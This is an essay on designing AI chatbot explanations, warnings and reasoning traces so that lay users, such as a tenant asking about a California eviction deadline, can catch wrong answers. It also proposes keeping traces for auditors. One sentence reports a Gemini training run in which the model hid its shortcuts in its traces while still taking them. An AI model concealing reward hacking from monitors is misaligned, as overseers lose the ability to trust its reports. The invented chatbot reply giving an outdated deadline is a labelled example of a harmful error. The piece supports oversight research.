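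On Monday, October 19, 2026, someone hands a tenant in California a court summons and complaint for eviction. According to Legal Services of Northern California's *I was just served with court eviction papers*, the tenant has ten court days to file a response, counting from the next day and skipping weekends and court holidays. The deadline is therefore Monday, November 2. After that, the landlord can ask for a default judgment, which means the tenant loses without a trial. Ionescu (2024), in *California Law Extends Response Time for Renters Facing Eviction*, cites an estimate that roughly 40 percent of California tenants facing eviction lose because they don't respond in time.

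The deadline used to be five court days. It changed on January 1, 2025, according to the San Francisco Rent Board's *Unlawful Detainers will require a 10 day response starting January 1, 2025*. San Diego Superior Court's *If you are served with a Summons and Unlawful Detainer complaint* still gave five days in June 2025. Ezel's *File your eviction answer in 30 minutes, without a lawyer*, which advertises an AI tool for completing the form, still gave five court days in May 2026.

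On October 27, the tenant tells a chatbot, "I got eviction papers on October 19. How long do I have to respond?" In this invented case, the chatbot relies on an outdated page:

> You had five court days to respond. Leaving out the weekend, those were October 20, 21, 22, 23 and 26. Your deadline passed yesterday.

The tenant can check the dates against a calendar and will find no mistake, because the error is in the rule. The tenant may be inclined to believe the answer, and so may give up with six days left. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) found that lay people could tell a language model's legal advice from a lawyer's but still favored the model's.

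### Show the system's accuracy on this kind of question

With this rule, the tenant might also see:

> In tests in September 2026, this assistant got 40 of 100 questions about California court deadlines wrong.

This is the equivalent of a fingerprint examiner's proficiency score, which made mock jurors more cautious when it was low. The wording of the error rate also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told people in a medical scenario the AI's error rate, framed either as accuracy or as a risk of error. Emphasizing the risk of error protected them better against bad advice.

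One overall accuracy figure for a product would help users much less than separate figures for each subject. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 of 100 questions about repairs correctly, but only 60 of 100 about court deadlines. A user who sees only the overall accuracy, 77.5 percent, has no reason to treat the two subjects differently. A user who sees both figures might accept the answers about repairs and take every question about deadlines to a legal aid office. That user would accept 95 of 155 right answers (61 percent) and 5 of 45 wrong ones (11 percent), and so achieve a discrimination of 50 percentage points without reading any reasoning.

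For deadline questions, though, the figure is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The tenant would know from it to check the answer, but not that the deadline is November 2.

The main difficulty is keeping the tests fair and current. Testers with an old answer key would mark the outdated answer "five court days" as correct. A company could also choose easy questions, so someone independent should set them. The EU's AI Act will require accuracy figures for high-risk systems, but those figures won't go to chatbot users.

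### Show the case against the answer

The value of this rule depends on which objection the model finds. It might write:

> This could be wrong. A California law changed the deadline from five to ten court days in January 2025.

Or it might write:

> This could be wrong. A court holiday would change the count.

An objection about the law would save the tenant's case. Raising a possible holiday instead would send the tenant back to the calendar, and finding no holiday there would make the wrong answer look better supported. A model that has relied on an outdated page may well produce the weaker objection, whereas the opposing party's expert in court has a reason to look for the real mistake.

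Evidence on the effect is mixed. Mock jurors who heard an opposing expert became more skeptical of both good and bad research. Palod and colleagues' two-sided display did better, but too few people saw it for the result to be conclusive.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a larger change. It argues that most displays, including those that withhold the recommendation at first, give people no useful information about any other option. It proposes that systems help people weigh their own hypotheses, an approach that *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) also explores under the name "evaluative AI". The tenant's screen could list five court days, ten court days and 20 days, with a dated source for each. Anyone can see that a page from 2023 is older than a law from 2025, so a non-expert would find this list easier to judge than a legal argument. The display still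 fails if the right option is missing from the list.

Users would have more to read, and some would reject right answers. These drawbacks are acceptable when the question is about an eviction deadline, because a tenant who believes a wrong answer may lose their home, which is worse than spending time on a call to a legal aid office to check a correct one.

### Show a short account and keep the full trace for auditors

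Suppose the chatbot's trace included this passage:

> The court's help page gives five days. Another page mentions ten days since 2025. The court's page is more official, so I'll use five.

The tenant sees only the short account, which omits the conflict. An auditor who later reads the trace could find the conflict and have the company fix the problem. Similarly, in American courts the opposing side receives the expert's full report, while jurors usually hear only the testimony. But the opposing side reads the report before the verdict, whereas an auditor would probably read the trace after this tenant had missed the deadline, so the rule would mostly protect later users.

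OpenAI already advises developers to show summaries of its open-weight models' traces instead of the full traces. Fernandes and colleagues lean toward summaries too, because verbose traces added little for users. They would also remove rhetorical touches and wording that makes the text sound like a person thinking.

Other evidence suggests that shortening an explanation may leave people more prone to overreliance. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies in which people received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network; in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full ones reduced it more. People could check the steps in these tasks, which is rarely true of a long trace about law or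 medicine. A good rule would therefore specify what a summary must keep, such as conflicts between sources. For the tenant, "another source gives ten days" would be more useful than the list of dates.

Keeping traces also creates a privacy risk, because conversations about eviction contain details of people's debts and families. Auditors would need legal authority and funding to read the traces, and companies would have to avoid training models to write traces that please auditors. When Google accidentally did something similar in a Gemini training run, the model wrote less about its shortcuts but did not take fewer.

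### Label summaries and post-hoc explanations

A label on the tenant's screen might read:

> A second model wrote this summary. It may leave out what decided the answer.

If the tenant then asked why the deadline was five days, the reply could carry a different label:

> The system wrote this explanation after its answer. It is not a record of how it reached the answer.

Fernandes and colleagues want companies to stop presenting traces as showing how a model works, and to avoid implying that a plausible trace means the answer is correct. Courts set a similar limit when a forensic expert repeats an absent analyst's findings, because nobody can question the analyst.

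Nobody appears to have tested whether labels like these change what users do. The nearest evidence concerns general warnings. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) recruited 400 people to answer two difficult LSAT questions and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of LSAT advice was right or wrong.

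One group saw the plain advice. Another also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the advice with red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The last group saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table covers LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discrimination (percentage points) |
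|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting and implied answers made people follow wrong advice less often, but people also seem to have followed right advice less often. Only the disclaimer improved both rates, and only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio of good to bad switches (p = 0.04). This evidence is fragile because each rate rests on at most about 100 judgments, so the 17-point gain in discrimination has a margin of error of at least 19 points. None of the aids improved people's use of advice about the jars.

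Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day. Their disclaimer gave readers something to do, which a label about who wrote the summary does not. The tenant might understand that label and still have no idea what to check. Labels cost almost nothing, so they are easy to require, but a company can also add one and assume it has done enough.

### Say what information the system lacked

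The tenant never mentioned who had sent the papers or how they arrived. Under this rule, the chatbot would point that out:

> You haven't said whether these papers came from a court, or whether someone handed them to you. If nobody handed them to you, you may have longer.

California Courts' *What happens if your tenant files a response* gives tenants 20 days to respond if they did not receive the papers in person. American experts must list the facts they considered, and the FDA recommends that medical software for professionals point out missing data.

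This rule relies on what non-experts do know, as with the tenant who doesn't know the law but knows who came to the door. Chatbots often fail to ask about such facts. In *Getting in the Door* (2024), researchers used language models to decide whether people qualified for free legal help. An expert judged the overall result correct in 73 percent of cases, but in 63 percent the model failed to ask follow-up questions that would have improved the interview. The same expert gave the tool perfect scores for clarity and overall satisfaction, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the missing questions.

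Another approach is to have users look for the system's assumptions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Some people first answered questions about what the plan assumed, and others answered "what if" questions about changing a step. People relied less on faulty output after the questions about assumptions than after the "what if" questions, although users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions.

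Displays can also show gaps in the system's sources. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a map of a company's files that highlights those a chatbot used and leaves the others visible. The map helped some of the 14 participants notice when the chatbot had used the wrong material, but they still had trouble verifying its answers.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) also measured behavior. Their tool splits an AI's answer into separate claims, matches each to evidence in scientific papers, and marks unsupported claims and omitted findings. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited one AI-written text with the tool and another with ordinary source links.

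| | Source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1, where 1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the AI less but kept just as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest this was because editing was hard work and participants had only about 20 minutes per task. But their measure of reliance counts changed words, so someone who corrected a false claim by adding "not" would appear to have relied on the AI almost completely. The result is good evidence that lower trust needn't lead to more editing, but weaker evidence that people left the errors in. The participants were also experienced researchers, and a tenant would probably find such a display harder to use.

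A system can report only the gaps it detects. Even after the tenant confirms that someone handed over the summons, the chatbot could still answer "five court days", because the missing fact was about the law. The rule would work better if it also required systems to disclose gaps in their sources, for example "The page I used for the five-day rule has no date." But users would then face more questions before getting an answer, and a long list of trivial gaps could hide the important one.

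### Ask for the user's own answer first

The chatbot could hold back its answer and ask:

> How long do you think you have to respond, and why?

Courts do nearly the opposite, since judges tell jurors to keep an open mind until they have heard all the evidence. The idea comes from research on "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before accepting its advice.

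In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

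| Finding the ingredient | No AI | Shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but left overall accuracy unchanged. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell slightly, from about 72 to 67 percent. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise note that forcing made people follow correct advice less often. Results did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so they don't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

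Later tests make the idea look less dependable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reexamined an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. It concluded that deciding first can improve how much people rely on the AI without necessarily helping them tell when its advice is better than their own judgment. According to *From Evidence to Decision*, experts who decide first may also ignore advice that is more accurate than their own judgment.

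Fernandes and colleagues recommend drawing out users' own reasoning first, for example by asking "What do you think?" while the model works. Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment seems to contradict this advice. All the participants decided alone first, yet they still agreed with the AI more often when it showed its reasoning.

The two are compatible, because Chen had no group that skipped the first decision and so can't show whether deciding first helped. The experiment does show that deciding first doesn't cancel the persuasive effect of displayed reasoning. Similarly, everyone in Bo's study answered first, and those who saw plain advice still switched to wrong LSAT answers 56 percent of the time. Fernandes and colleagues did not test their recommendation directly. They designed their full-trace display to encourage users to form a tentative answer before the AI's appeared, and the group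 that saw it did worst, although that group also used a different model.

Asking people for their own answer first probably makes them rely somewhat less on AI in general. Whether that helps depends on what they know. People in the meal experiment could find the right ingredient about half the time on the questions the AI got wrong, so deferring to it could mean giving up a correct answer. The tenant has no idea how long the deadline is, so a guess would add nothing. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes a design that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, and asks the person first only when the person is. For non-experts, a better version of the rule would ask for facts, such as how the papers arrived, and leave the legal conclusion to a source they can check.

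Whether a chatbot helps also depends on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people write a reasoned decision based on documents of varying reliability. Those who began without a chatbot wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes, but those who had one from the start did better when they had only 10. A tenant who believes the deadline is today is more like the people with 10 minutes.

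### Test displays on users before calling them safeguards

This rule would change what the company may claim. Until it had evidence, the reasoning panel might carry a notice:

> We have not tested whether this text helps people spot wrong answers.

Bo and colleagues urge AI developers to test aids meant to help users on real people instead of relying on benchmarks or simulated users. The FDA's guidance on medical software only raises the possibility of such tests. American judges apply the same principle of checking performance when they ask how often an expert's technique gives wrong results before they let jurors hear the testimony.

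The case for testing is that users' opinions are a poor substitute for it. Users preferred the less effective questions in Ghosh's experiment, and the legal interview tool got perfect satisfaction scores even though it missed some questions. In Bo's LSAT task, people's confidence rose more after bad decisions about the advice than after good ones.

To test the tenant's chatbot, researchers should recruit renters without legal training and show them right and wrong answers about deadlines. The wrong answers should include outdated rules and missing facts, since the product could realistically make those mistakes. The reasoning should appear as it does in the product, inside a closed panel if that is how users find it. Researchers should measure separately how often renters accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, then repeat the test some weeks later to see whether people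 have stopped reading the warnings.

Suppose people accept 50 percent of wrong answers without the display, and the company hopes the display will reduce this to 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change, the company would need about 385 judgments of wrong answers for each version, with and without the display. If each person judged four wrong answers, that would take roughly 100 people per version, and more in practice because one person's judgments tend to be alike.

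Paying participants for such a test would cost little. Bo and colleagues paid theirs an average of about $1.35 each, or about $540 for all 400, before any recruitment fees. Hiring lawyers to write and check the questions would cost much more, and a company that changes its model every few months would have to keep repeating the test. Even a good result might not hold for ordinary users, because the participants would know they were in a study.

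### Objections to the rules

Most of these rules make people do more work, and people may respond by ignoring the advice. Bo's participants who had to work out the AI's estimate themselves spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as those who saw it plainly. Many of them kept their own answer. Companies could reduce the burden by reserving extra questions and counterarguments for subjects such as eviction and medicines, where a mistake does serious harm. But the system would then have to recognize those subjects, and it might miss a possible eviction when a user writes only "I got some papers from my landlord".

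AI companies also want to stop rivals from copying their models by training on the traces. None of these rules requires a company to publish a full trace. A company could show traces to auditors in confidence, as European companies must do with trade secrets in disputes over automated decisions. Traces could still leak, so companies can fairly ask for strict limits on who sees them. They have a weaker case for withholding accuracy figures or user test results, which reveal much less about how to build the model.

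Users like visible thinking, so companies could object that stricter rules would make their products less appealing. In Fernandes's experiment, ratings of how interesting and exciting the AI was to use rose from 0.73 to 1.31, on a scale from −3 to 3, when people saw a summary. That is a legitimate reason to offer the panel, but people who enjoyed the AI more also overestimated their own scores by more. Users may also prefer the riskier design. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of veterinary imaging, people who saw the AI's findings immediately were more likely to anchor on them than people who made a provisional diagnosis first, yet they rated the findings as more useful. A company can keep a popular display as long as it doesn't advertise it as protection against errors.

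Researchers would lose the most if companies showed only short accounts. The full-trace result from Fernandes and colleagues is hard to interpret because OpenAI hides GPT-5's raw traces. Open-weight models give researchers complete traces, but their results may not apply to the products most people use. A rule that requires companies to keep traces for auditors should therefore also give independent researchers access, with users' personal details removed. Otherwise only the companies could check whether their summaries omit details like the sentence that would have saved the tenant's case.
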